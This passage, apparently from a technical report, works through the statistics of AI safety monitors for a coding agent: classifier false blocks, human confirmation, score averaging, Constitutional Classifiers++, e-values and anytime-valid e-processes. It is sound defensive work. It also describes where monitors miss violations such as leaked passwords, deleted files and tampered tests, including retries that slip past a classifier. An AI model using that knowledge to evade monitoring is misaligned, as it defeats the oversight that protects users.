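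These limits act as a second test, applied to the session instead of the action. If errors were independent, false blocks would almost never trigger it. The probability of three false blocks in a row would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million, at any given point, and about 0.001% of sessions with 200 checked actions would contain such a run. Twenty false blocks in one session would practically never happen.

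But false blocks are unlikely to be independent. According to the same documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. If it hasn't been told that a server belongs to the company, it will probably block the second attempt to use that server as well as the first. In the table, the overall false-block rate stays at 0.4% of harmless actions, and only the chance that one false block directly follows another changes.

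| Chance of another false block right after one | Sessions with any false block | Sessions with three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 55% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 52% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

When false blocks cluster, fewer sessions have any false block than the independence calculation predicts, but hundreds or thousands of times as many have three in a row. The second test would interrupt about 470 harmless sessions a day at 50% and about 36 at 10%, against the target of 50. A team can't work out which of these to expect from the single-action rate of 0.4%, so it has to count the interruptions in whole sessions.

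Retries also give a dangerous plan more than one chance to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and the agent tries three versions of the same one, at least one version gets through 43% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that catches one version will tend to catch the others, and most retries are presumably safer than the original.

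The second test also needs someone to respond to it. In the March version, an automated run with no user present ended when it reached a limit. According to later documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action.

### People as the confirming monitor

Could a person confirm the classifier's alarms? In its August 2026 study, Anthropic compared auto mode with the 1,053 paid testers on the same dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, while the testers refused 143, the 13.6% mentioned earlier. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. From these figures we can fill in the rest:

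| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to object would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. Letting either one block a command would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone. The misses also weren't independent. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands auto mode missed. A more careful reviewer might do much better, but a confirming monitor with a high miss rate gives the whole system a high miss rate, however good the first monitor is.

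The study doesn't compare false alarms, because it counts only dangerous commands. The closest figure from normal use is the 10% of Gusto's sessions that include a block, rightly or wrongly. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, a session would have a 10% chance of at least one after only 26 checked actions. Gusto's figure may be this low because its sessions are short, its blocks cluster, or the classifier has improved. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and the later documentation gives Sonnet 5 as the default.

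### Averaging the scores

Votes and simple cascades use only yes-or-no decisions, so a monitor that falls just short of its threshold counts the same as one that found nothing suspicious. A weighted average of the scores keeps this information. Suppose two monitors have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1 and correlation *r*, and that a violation raises their means by $d_1$ and $d_2$. The average with weights *w* and 1 − *w* then separates violations from harmless sessions by

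$$\frac{w d_1+(1-w)d_2}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)r}}$$

standard deviations. Two equally good monitors should have equal weights, and the separation is then $d\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$. With correlation 0.6 that is 12% more than for one monitor, and with independent errors 41% more. For unequal monitors, the best weight on the first is proportional to $d_1-r\,d_2$. A weak monitor that is strongly correlated with a good one can therefore deserve no weight at all.

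To compare the rules fairly, a team should set the thresholds so that each rule has the same false alarm rate. The next table uses the same two monitors as before, with a combined false alarm rate of 1% in every row.

| Rule, all with 1% false alarms | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 20% |
| Either of two | 8% | 15% |
| Both of two | 6% | 14% |
| Average of two scores | 2% | 11% |

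Requiring confirmation now reduces misses too, because each monitor can use a lower threshold. With correlation 0.6, each could raise a false alarm on 3.6% of harmless sessions by itself. A team that adds a confirming monitor but keeps the old thresholds gets the 30% miss rate from the earlier table.

The team can set these thresholds without knowing the correlation by treating the combination as one monitor and calibrating it on session maxima, as before. For each action, it calculates a combined score on a common scale: the lower of the two scores if both monitors must agree, the second highest of three for a two-out-of-three vote, or the weighted average.

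### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combine a cascade with a weighted average. Their system screens conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which scores the model's internal activity at almost no extra cost, checks every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system calls a separate language-model classifier, and the final score is

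$$0.55\times\text{probe score}+0.45\times\text{classifier score}.$$

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The final decision uses the probe's score again, alongside the classifier's, because the two make rather different mistakes. On about 7,000 test conversations, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other, and averaging in the probe improved detection more than averaging in a second language-model classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

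Because the probe contributes to both stages, multiplying their separate false alarm rates also doesn't give the overall rate. A harmless exchange that passes the first threshold has a high probe score, which counts for more than half of the final score. If the probe's score is too low, the system never runs the classifier, even on an exchange that the classifier would have scored as highly suspicious.

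In December 2025 the team ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its decisions. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first published version of Constitutional Classifiers. The flag rate counts justified refusals as well as false alarms. The paper describes the 0.05% as a share of production traffic, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". If violations are very rare, the difference is small and the false alarm rate can be at most slightly above 0.05%. But if one query in 5,000 were a violation and the system caught them all, 0.02 percentage points of the 0.05 would be correct refusals.

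The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also isn't all due to the probe or the combined score. Cunningham and colleagues report the following for other systems they built:

| System | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 0.036% | 28 |
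| Probe, then weighted average | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The earlier cascade refused fewer queries than the final system, so the clearest gain from the probe is an eightfold reduction in compute. Paid testers who tried to defeat the safeguards found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the earlier cascade. The rate is lower for the final system, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. These counts also don't give a miss rate, because they depend on the testers' skill and persistence.

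## Merging evidence from several monitors with e-values

Averaging the monitors' scores requires joint calibration, which isn't always practical. Averaging p-values avoids this, but the average must be doubled to remain valid. A team can average e-values without joint calibration or doubling, however the monitors' errors depend on one another.

Suppose that five of the coding agent's monitors report these e-values for one session:

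| Leaked passwords | Deleted files | Tampering with tests | Fourth monitor | Fifth monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To keep the numbers small, the limit on false alarms in this example is 5% instead of 1%.

### A bet against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet. Before the session, someone pays $1 for a ticket whose payout depends on the monitor's score. If the session is harmless, the ticket pays at most $1 on average. The password ticket paid $90, which is a reason to doubt that the session was harmless. A $1 payout only returns the stake, so it is no evidence either way.

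To limit false alarms to a rate *a*, the team raises an alarm when the e-value is at least 1/*a*. This follows from Markov's inequality:

$$1\;\ge\;E[e]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{a}\,P\!\left(e\ge\frac{1}{a}\right).$$

The second inequality holds because *e* is at least 1/*a* whenever there is an alarm, and never negative otherwise. Multiplying by *a* gives a false alarm rate of at most *a*. The threshold is therefore 20 for a 5% limit and 100 for a 1% limit. This also makes 1/*e* (or 1, if that is smaller) a valid p-value, and Vovk and Wang show that no other conversion ever gives a smaller one.

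The bound is exact for a ticket that pays $20 in 5% of harmless sessions and nothing in the rest. For most other e-values it is loose, which makes them less sensitive than good p-values.

### Building an e-value

The standard way to build an e-value is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed score in a session with a violation by its probability in a harmless session. If these probabilities are *q*(*s*) and *p*(*s*), the expected value in harmless sessions is

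$$\sum_s p(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}=\sum_s q(s)=1.$$

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 0.1% of harmless sessions and 80% of sessions with a violation. Its e-value is 0.8/0.001 = 800 when it raises an alarm and 0.2/0.999, or about 0.2, when it doesn't. The average e-value over harmless sessions is 0.001 × 800 + 0.999 × (0.2/0.999) = 1, as required.

These payouts are still valid e-values if the monitor actually catches only 50% of violations, though they are not the most sensitive ones. But if its false alarm rate is actually 0.2%, the expected payout in harmless sessions is 1.8, so the guarantee fails.

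For continuous scores, even a good estimate of the harmless distribution may not be enough to produce a valid e-value. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with normally distributed data whose standard deviation is estimated from a separate sample. Dividing by the estimate gives the scores slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. A likelihood ratio computed as if the scores were normal then has an infinite expected value under the null hypothesis, because the ratio grows exponentially with the score.

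A calibration set of *n* harmless sessions avoids this problem. The team can divide the new session's highest score by the average of all *n* + 1 highest scores, including the new one. If harmless sessions are exchangeable and the scores are positive, each of the *n* + 1 sessions has the same expected ratio, and the ratios always average 1, so the new session's ratio is an e-value. The soft-rank e-value in the textbook by Ramdas and Wang refines this idea. Raw scores between 0 and 1 would rarely give a large ratio, so the team would first apply a fixed transformation that spreads out the high scores. The e-value can't exceed *n* + 1, or 1,000 with 999 calibration sessions.

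### Converting a p-value

A team that already has p-values can convert them to e-values with any decreasing, non-negative function *f* whose area under the curve between 0 and 1 is at most 1. For a p-value that is uniform under the null hypothesis, that area is the expected value of *f*(*p*). Any other valid p-value tends to be larger, so *f*(*p*) tends to be smaller. One such function is 1/(2√*p*), from the family $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where κ is between 0 and 1. The table compares it with two others, one of which averages the whole family.

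| p-value | 1/(2√*p*) | Average over all κ | 1,000 if *p* ≤ 0.001, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 118 | 1,000 |

Converting a p-value to an e-value weakens the evidence. A p-value of 0.001 is far below 0.05, but 1/(2√*p*) converts it to an e-value of only 15.8. An alarm at the 5% level needs an e-value of at least 20, which requires a p-value of 0.000625 or less. Converting 15.8 back gives a p-value of 1/15.8, or about 0.063.

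The team has to choose the function before seeing the p-value. Choosing the best κ after seeing *p* = 0.001 would give a value of 53. People sometimes report this maximum, but Vovk and Wang warn that it isn't a valid e-value. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is infinite.

### Averages and products

The average of any *m* e-values is an e-value, because expectations add even when the e-values are dependent:

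$$E\!\left[\frac{e_1+\dots+e_m}{m}\right]=\frac{E[e_1]+\dots+E[e_m]}{m}\le 1.$$

The same proof works for a weighted average if the team fixes the weights in advance and they add up to 1. In the example, the average is 153/5 = 30.6, which is above 20, so the system raises an alarm. The false alarm rate of this rule is at most 5%.

Multiplying the five e-values would give a much larger number, 5,400. The product is valid if the e-values are independent, because its expected value is then the product of their expected values. But suppose five monitors all report the same e-value, which is 2 or 0 with equal chance. The product is then 32 or 0 with equal chance, so its expected value is 16. A rule that raises an alarm at 20 would interrupt half of all harmless sessions instead of 5%. The average of the five is still 2 or 0 with equal chance, so it is a valid e-value.

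The product of dependent e-values is still an e-value if they are sequential, meaning that each has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it. In betting terms, each ticket must be fairly priced after the buyer has seen how the earlier ones paid out. This also lets evidence accumulate from one action to the next.

The two password monitors from the earlier example show how much this condition matters. Each has a 1% false alarm rate, and half of its false alarms coincide with one from the other. Assume that each catches 80% of leaks, so that an alarm by itself has an e-value of 80. Multiplying the e-values of two alarms would give 6,400, but both alarms occur in 0.5% of harmless sessions, so the expected value of the product in those sessions would be about 32. The second alarm adds little evidence because it accompanies half of the first monitor's false alarms. Given an alarm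 from the first monitor, an alarm from the second should therefore have an e-value of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 (if the misses are independent), which makes the valid product 128.

To calibrate the second monitor's e-value so that it can be multiplied by the first's, the team needs data on how the second monitor behaves after a false alarm from the first. Without such data, the team should average the two e-values.

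Even when the product of the e-values is valid, it can be a poor choice if the monitors look for different behaviours. In the normal model with a shift of 3.93, the likelihood ratio is typically about 2,300 for the monitor that checks for the violation and about 0.0004 for each of the other nine. The average of all ten is 230, enough for an alarm at the 1% level, but the product is almost zero. Pournaderi also avoids products across coordinates, because a few real signals can't offset the small values from all the others.

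Multiplying e-values works better than averaging them when there are many weak pieces of evidence about the same question. Vovk and Wang simulated up to 10,000 independent observations whose mean differed from the null value by a tenth of a standard deviation. The product of the e-values eventually matched Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, while the average provided hardly any evidence over the first 1,000 observations.

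### Which merging rules can't be improved

No rule that treats the monitors alike and is valid under any dependence can get more than 30.6 out of these five e-values. Suppose that in one out of every 30.6 harmless sessions, the five monitors report the values 90, 60, 1, 1 and 1 in random order, and that in all other harmless sessions they all report 0. Each monitor averages 30.6 in the first kind of session, so its expected value over all harmless sessions is 30.6/30.6 = 1, and all five report valid e-values. But a rule that turned these five numbers into more than 30.6 would have an expected value above 1, so it would not be valid.

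Vovk and Wang use this argument to show that whenever a symmetric rule gives more than 1, the average gives at least as much. Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, extends the result to rules that treat the monitors differently. Of these, only weighted averages can't be improved, and they may also give some weight to the constant 1.

This fits the coding agent's written budget well. Each monitor's weight is its share of the total, 12.5% for a severe monitor and 5% for a moderate one. The unused reserve becomes a weight of 20% on the constant 1. If all the other monitors report 0, a severe monitor needs an e-value of about 798 to trigger an alarm, and a moderate one needs 1,996.

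There are many more good rules for sequential e-values. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, prove that for each of them, some betting strategy always does at least as well. A betting strategy starts with $1 and sets, before each ticket, the share of the current money to stake. Staking everything on every ticket gives the product of the e-values, and setting aside an equal part of the original dollar for each ticket gives their average. Another option is to average the products of all ten pairs of monitors' e-values, which would give 585 in the example. Of these rules, only the average is safe for the five monitors unless the team knows that their e-values are sequential or independent.

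### Finding out which behaviour caused the alarm

The average of 30.6 is evidence that something is wrong with this session, but a reviewer also wants to know what. The simplest method is Bonferroni's, which gives each of the five monitors a limit of 1% and therefore a threshold of 100. The e-values of 90 and 60 are both below that, so this method identifies no behaviour. Used by itself, it wouldn't have raised the alarm either.

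Closed testing, the principle behind Holm's method, can do better. With averages as the tests, every group of monitors that includes the one for a behaviour has to average at least 20. There are 16 such groups for each monitor, and these are the ones that matter:

| Group | Average for leaked passwords | Average for deleted files |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor alone | 90 | 60 |
| With one monitor at 1 | 45.5 | 30.5 |
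| With two monitors at 1 | 30.7 | 20.7 |
| With three monitors at 1 | 23.3 | 15.8 |
| All five monitors | 30.6 | 30.6 |

The evidence for the leaked password passes every test. The evidence for the deleted files fails one, because an average e-value of 15.8 is too low to rule out that files, tests and the other two behaviours are all fine. The reviewer therefore gets an alarm about the password, and the file deletion remains unconfirmed.

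This keeps the FWER, the probability of even one false report, within 5%. The average of the e-values from all monitors whose behaviours are absent from the session is also an e-value, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. Closed testing can report an absent behaviour only if this average reaches 20. The proof doesn't assume independence, and the team doesn't have to know which behaviours are absent.

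With ten monitors there are 1,023 groups, but nobody has to check them all. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, show that it is enough to compare each e-value with a single cut-off:

$$\frac{1}{a}+\sum_{j:\,e_j<1/a}\Big(\frac{1}{a}-e_j\Big).$$

The sum covers every monitor with an e-value below 1/*a*. In the example, three monitors are each 19 short of 20, so the cut-off is 20 + 3 × 19 = 77, which the e-value of 90 passes but the e-value of 60 doesn't. The sum leaves out monitors at or above 20 because adding one to a group never lowers the group's average below 20, so the hardest group to pass doesn't include them.

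The average may raise an alarm even when no individual monitor can be singled out. If the five e-values were 40, 40, 40, 1 and 1, the average would be 24.4, enough to interrupt the session. But the cut-off for singling out a monitor would be 58, which none of the five reaches, so the reviewer would have to look for the problem without knowing which of the three monitors with high e-values to believe.

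### Does averaging avoid the multiplicity correction?

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, recommends averaging e-values when a system runs several checks, because "there is no multiple-testing correction". This is correct for the paper's purpose, which is to check at several levels whether one forecaster's stated uncertainty is right, for instance whether 90% of outcomes fall inside its 90% intervals. All the checks test one null hypothesis and together give a single pass or fail.

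When monitors check for separate behaviours, the average of their e-values tests only whether at least one of those behaviours occurred. Suppose a team raised an alarm based on the average and then reported every behaviour whose monitor had an e-value of at least 20. In a session with a real password leak, the password monitor might push the average above 20 every time. Each of the other four monitors could then falsely report its own behaviour with probability up to 5%, and the FWER could reach 20%. Closed testing prevents this, but it is itself a multiplicity correction, and it raised the cut-off in the example from 20 to 77.

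Even for the single yes-or-no question, the team still corrects for the number of monitors, because it divides by that number when averaging. If four of the five monitors report 0, the fifth needs an e-value of 100, the Bonferroni threshold, to bring the average to 20. If the four report 1, the fifth needs 96. Adding five more monitors that also report 1 to the original example would lower the average from 30.6 to 15.8, so there would be no alarm even though the evidence about passwords and files hasn't changed.

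Averaging is never worse than applying Bonferroni to the same e-values, since one e-value of at least *m*/*a* is enough to bring the average to 1/*a*. But it does much better only when several monitors have high e-values at once. With the all-or-nothing conversion in the earlier table, the two methods are identical. If each of ten monitors has an e-value of 1,000 when its p-value is at most 0.001, and 0 otherwise, the average reaches 100 as soon as one p-value is that low, which is Bonferroni's method with a 1% budget.

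Vovk and colleagues show that, for a fixed error level, a team can reproduce any rule for merging dependent p-values by converting them to e-values, using the right conversion for that level, and averaging the results. They call it a "poor procedure" to use one conversion for every level and then turn the average back into a p-value.

### Comparisons with p-value methods

For the coding agent, the likelihood ratios would catch fewer violations than the p-values. In the normal model, with ten monitors and a 1% budget, a single monitor has to report about 1,000 to trigger an alarm. This corresponds to a score of 3.72, compared with 3.09 for Bonferroni with p-values:

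| Rule | Harmless sessions interrupted | Violations caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni with p-values | 1% | 4.0 |
| Average of likelihood ratios, threshold 100 | 0.1% | 2.9 |

The average uses only a tenth of the false-alarm budget because the bound from Markov's inequality must also hold for much less favourable e-values than these. If the monitors are independent, the team could lower the threshold for the average from 100 to about 8 and again catch roughly four violations a day. But finding that threshold would require joint calibration, which the threshold of 100 doesn't need.

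Pournaderi measured the same effect on strongly dependent evidence by testing whether a single observation with many coordinates fits a given distribution. The test's result depends on the order of the coordinates, so Pournaderi ran it in 12 random orders and merged the results with one of three rules. The second column below shows the false alarm rate at a nominal 5% limit when the distribution has to be estimated. The next two columns are for a known distribution, with each rule's threshold set by simulation to give an actual false alarm rate of 5%.

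| Rule | False alarms at nominal 5% | Detected, one coordinate shifted | Detected, all coordinates shifted | Largest gap to the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of e-values | 0.1% | 73% | 66% | 2 points |
| Twice the mean p-value | 0.8% to 1.2% | 73% | 58% | 21 points |
| Bonferroni | 1.4% to 2.0% | 71% | 69% | 7 points |

The last column covers 20 settings, including some that screened 200 observations at once. The average of e-values ranked first in seven and second in the other thirteen, so it is a sensible default for a team that will recalibrate anyway and doesn't know what kind of signal to expect. The 12 orders are all views of the same data, so they are more like several judges of one behaviour than ten monitors for different behaviours.

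Vovk and Wang compared closed testing with averaged e-values to Holm's method in simulations where half of the null hypotheses were false. With 20 hypotheses, the adjusted e-values for the false ones were around 100, equivalent to a p-value of 0.01, while Holm's method gave p-values of about 0.0005. With 200 hypotheses, the e-values fell to around 10, too low for an alarm at the 5% level, but Holm's p-values were still about 0.005. Vovk and Wang point out that they were aiming for good e-values. Averaging did at least as well by that criterion, because converting Holm's p-values to e-values would have removed their advantage.

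Hartog and Lei constructed a case in which closed testing with e-values has the advantage. Each of ten tests gives an e-value of 100 if its result is among the most extreme 1% expected under the null hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. When the null hypothesis is false, the e-value is 100 about 99% of the time. At the 5% level, an e-value must reach a cut-off of 20, plus another 20 for each test that gives 0. If six tests give 100, the cut-off is 100 and closed testing identifies all six. If only five do, the cut-off is 120 and closed testing identifies none, whereas Holm's method would identify at least one about 97% of the time. Closed testing with e-values could help with an agent that leaks passwords, deletes logs and tampers with tests in one session, but most of the coding agent's violations presumably set off only one monitor.

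Hartog and Lei themselves advise against e-values when good p-values are available and the amount of data is fixed, because the easier merging generally doesn't make up for the weaker individual tests. For the coding agent, this advice favours joint calibration where possible and Bonferroni with p-values otherwise.

### Choosing the response after seeing the evidence

With e-values, unlike p-values, the team can also decide how strongly to respond after seeing the value. Suppose it measures the loss from each response to a harmless session and wants the average loss in those sessions to be at most *b*. It can allow a response with loss *C* only when the e-value is at least *C*/*b*. Then *C* never exceeds *b* times the e-value, so the expected loss in harmless sessions is at most *b*, however many responses are available.

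Suppose a pause counts as a loss of 1, locking the user's account counts as a loss of 50, and the average loss per harmless session must not exceed 0.01. The system can stay within this limit by pausing at an e-value of 100 and locking the account at 5,000. The corresponding p-value thresholds would be 0.01 and 0.0002, but with these, 0.98% of harmless sessions could be paused and another 0.02% could lead to a locked account. The average loss would then be 0.0198, nearly twice the limit, and the excess would grow with more levels of response.

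Hartog and Lei prove the same kind of guarantee for closed testing, so the team could also choose the error level for identifying behaviours after seeing the e-values. With Holm's method and p-values, the corresponding expected loss can be infinite. Ramdas and Wang state that, with more than two possible actions, every decision rule that controls risk in this sense must be based on e-values.

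## Checking after every action without inflating the error

A monitor can check after every action without inflating the error if its threshold is calibrated on session maxima and new sessions resemble the calibration sessions, including in length. If the team can't assume this resemblance, it has to limit the errors of the checks themselves.

The simplest way is to apply the union bound over time. Each check gets its own limit, and the limits add up to the session's 1% budget. If nobody knows how many checks there will be, the shares have to shrink fast enough for an endless series to have a finite sum. A common choice makes them proportional to 1/*t*². These terms add up to π²/6, so the limit at check *t* is

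$$a_t=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{a}{t^2}.$$

| Check | Equal shares of 1% over 200 checks | Shares proportional to 1/*t*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.61% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0061% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 0.000015% |
| 2,000 | Nothing left | 0.00000015% |

The guarantee holds under any dependence between checks, but violations late in a session are hard to catch. If a violation raises the score at one action by 3.93 standard deviations, the first check has a 92% chance of catching it, while check 200 has only a 12% chance. Calibrating check 200 by conformal risk control would also require about 6.6 million harmless sessions, or more than three and a half years of traffic.

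The union bound is also stricter than necessary when checks reuse the same data. Clinical trials, which usually plan only a few interim analyses, address this with group-sequential designs, which account for the overlap in data between analyses. With five equally spaced analyses and an overall error limit of 5%, Pocock's design tests each one at about 1.6%, compared with 1% under the union bound. The O'Brien–Fleming design is very strict at first and tests the last one at about 4%. Such designs suit a team that reviews a batch of sessions at a few set times, but they are awkward for a monitor that checks after every action in a session of unknown length.

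### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

The alternative is to keep one running total of evidence instead of making a new test at each check. In betting terms, the monitor starts with $1 and bets on each action before seeing it. If the bets are fair whenever the session is harmless, the running total $M_t$ is a test martingale. It starts at 1, is never negative, and satisfies

$$E[M_t\mid\text{everything seen before action }t]=M_{t-1}.$$

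Multiplying sequential e-values gives such a total, or one whose expected next value is even lower, which is also safe.

A gambler in a fair game can't make a profit on average by choosing when to leave, because leaving is the same as staking nothing from then on, which is also a fair bet. So $M_t$ is an e-value at any stopping time, which is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has been seen so far. Any running total with this property is an e-process.

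E-processes are more general than test martingales, which helps because "harmless" covers many kinds of session, and one set of bets may not be fair for all of them. In that case, the team can run a separate game against each kind and report the lowest total. For a harmless session of any kind, the lowest total never exceeds the martingale for that kind, so its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1.

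**Ville's inequality** turns this into a limit on false alarms. Let $e_t$ be an e-process, and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/*a*. Pick any number of checks *n*, and let τ be the check with the first alarm, or check *n* if there has been no alarm by then. This is a stopping time, so

$$1\;\ge\;E[e_\tau]\;\ge\;\frac1a\,P\!\left(e_t\ge\frac1a\text{ for some }t\le n\right).$$

The second step applies Markov's inequality, as for a single e-value. The probability of a false alarm within *n* checks is therefore at most *a*. This bound doesn't depend on *n*, so it also holds over an unlimited number of checks.

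According to Ramdas and Wang, every alarm rule with this guarantee can be written as a rule that raises the alarm when an e-process reaches 1/*a*. The process is 0 until the alarm and 1/*a* afterwards. Its expected value at any stopping time is 1/*a* times the probability that the alarm has been raised by then. That probability is at most *a*, so the expected value is at most 1, as the definition of an e-process requires.

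They also show that one e-process can continue from where another stopped. If a cheap monitor's evidence reaches 30, for instance, the company could switch to an expensive monitor for the remaining actions and multiply the 30 by the new monitor's evidence. The company can use everything seen so far to decide when to switch and which monitor to switch to.

### Counting flags

Suppose that in a harmless session, a monitor flags each action with probability at most 1%, given everything that happened before. The team bets that a violation raises the probability to 5%. Each flag then multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each action without a flag multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. In a harmless session, the expected factor is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1 if the flag rate is 1%, and less if the rate is lower.

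With a limit of 1%, the alarm threshold is 100. Three flags at the very start bring the evidence to 125, so they trigger an alarm. Later flags have to make up for the actions without one:

| Flags so far | Alarm if the latest flag comes no later than action |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 5 | 88 |
| 6 | 128 |
| 7 | 168 |
| 8 | 208 |

A session of 200 actions therefore needs about eight flags by the end. A harmless session averages two, and a session with a 5% flag rate averages ten.

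The guarantee depends on the condition "given everything that happened before". Suppose a fifth of harmless sessions have a flag rate of 5%, perhaps because they work with fake passwords, and the rest have no flags. The average flag rate for harmless actions is still 1%, but the test cannot distinguish sessions in the first group from violations, and about 17% of all harmless sessions would set off an alarm. After a few flags, a session is almost certainly in the first group, so the chance of another flag is 5% and the bets are no longer fair. A team should therefore measure how often harmless actions are flagged after earlier flags, as well as the overall rate. It could also calibrate the threshold on the highest evidence in each harmless session, as E-valuator does, but it would then again need calibration sessions that resemble the new ones.

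As with a single e-value, a wrong guess about violations costs only sensitivity. With a guess of 5%, the evidence tends to shrink whenever the real flag rate is below 2.5%. (Even with the right guess, a rate of 2% would take roughly 1,200 actions to detect because it is so close to 1%.)

One remedy is to split the initial dollar equally among several guesses, such as 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The average of the four test martingales is also a test martingale, and it is always at least a quarter of the largest. At a true rate of 5%, splitting the dollar delays the alarm by at most about 34 actions on average. The team can also update its guess from earlier actions in the session. In simulations by Vovk and Wang with 500 observations, updating the guess eventually produced more evidence than keeping a fixed guess that was a third of the true value.

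### Compared with a fixed session threshold

If every session has 200 actions, the team could raise an alarm at the seventh flag. The next table compares this rule with the e-process, assuming that flags are independent and that each action has a 1% chance of being flagged in harmless sessions and a 5% chance, from the first action, in sessions with a violation.

| | E-process reaches 100 | Seventh flag |
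|---|---|---|
| False alarms in harmless sessions of 200 actions | 0.48% | 0.43% |
| Violations caught by action 88 | 47% | 15% |
| Violations caught by action 200 | 83% | 88% |
| False alarms in harmless sessions of 2,000 actions | At most 1% | Over 99.9% |

When the session length is known in advance, the fixed threshold catches more violations with slightly fewer false alarms. The e-process uses only half of its 1% error budget in 200 actions because its guarantee has to cover any number of further actions. But it catches violations sooner when flags come early, and it stays within its budget in sessions ten times as long, where the fixed threshold would interrupt nearly every harmless session.

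Both rules allow checking after every action, so that is not enough reason to prefer an e-process. The e-process is worth its drawbacks when the length of a session can depend on the results, for instance if a reviewer lets a suspicious session continue in order to collect more evidence. It also helps when sessions may run much longer than any the team has seen.

Sequential tests can need less data than fixed-length tests. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, the best fixed-length test needs 280 tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. A sequential test that stops when the evidence rises to 20 or falls to 0.05 needs about 139 on average, whichever coin it is. Monitoring gets only part of this saving. A monitor has to keep watching a session that looks harmless, since a violation could still come later. The sequential test also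 sometimes needs more than 280 tosses, and a session of fixed length can't be extended.

### A runtime example

Betting monitors already work in simpler settings than coding. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether an agent's surroundings still behave as a mathematical model predicts. If the model is wrong, a safety proof based on it may not hold. The null hypothesis is that the probability of each next state lies within a range given by the model. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 for every probability in that range, and the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/*a*.

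In one example, an agent walks along a line of cells. According to the model, a step to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, but an unmodelled wind raises it to 95%. A bet that pays 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip is fair, because its expected payoff under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the agent always steps right in the wind, the wealth from this bet would take about 67 steps to reach 20, the threshold for a 5% limit. A bolder bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and nothing for a slip has a higher expected payoff in the wind, but it loses everything at the first slip. Growth in the expected wealth is therefore not enough, and a good bet also has to make the logarithm of the wealth grow.

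The information behind the bets also makes a large difference. In another version of this example, where the agent mostly tries to go left, a monitor that knew the true wind would need about 130 steps on average:

| What the monitor learns from | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| Each cell and action separately | 2,100 |
| How well the model predicted each step | 1,200 |
| The agent's position before and after each step | 350 |

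The first monitor has to detect the same wind separately in every cell, and the second can't distinguish left from right. The third, a new method from Kurečka and colleagues, averages the wealth of 300 bettors with different strategies.

The tests covered 925 cases in 23 environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps per case and a 5% limit on false alarms. In all 148 cases where the model's ranges were correct, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. A monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 of the runs with a wrong model. The new method failed to raise an alarm in 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for monitors based on the two earlier designs. It took at most 6.5 milliseconds per step on average in every environment.

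These environments were standard probability models and grid worlds, with a known list of possible next states. Nobody has a comparable model of what a harmless coding agent will do next, so a coding monitor would have to bet on something simpler, such as its own flags.

### Confidence sequences

A reviewer may want an estimate of a session's flag rate as well as an alarm. An ordinary 99% confidence interval is valid for a single check. If the reviewer recalculates it after every action, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate grows well above 1%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a stated probability, such as 99%, that all of them contain the true value.

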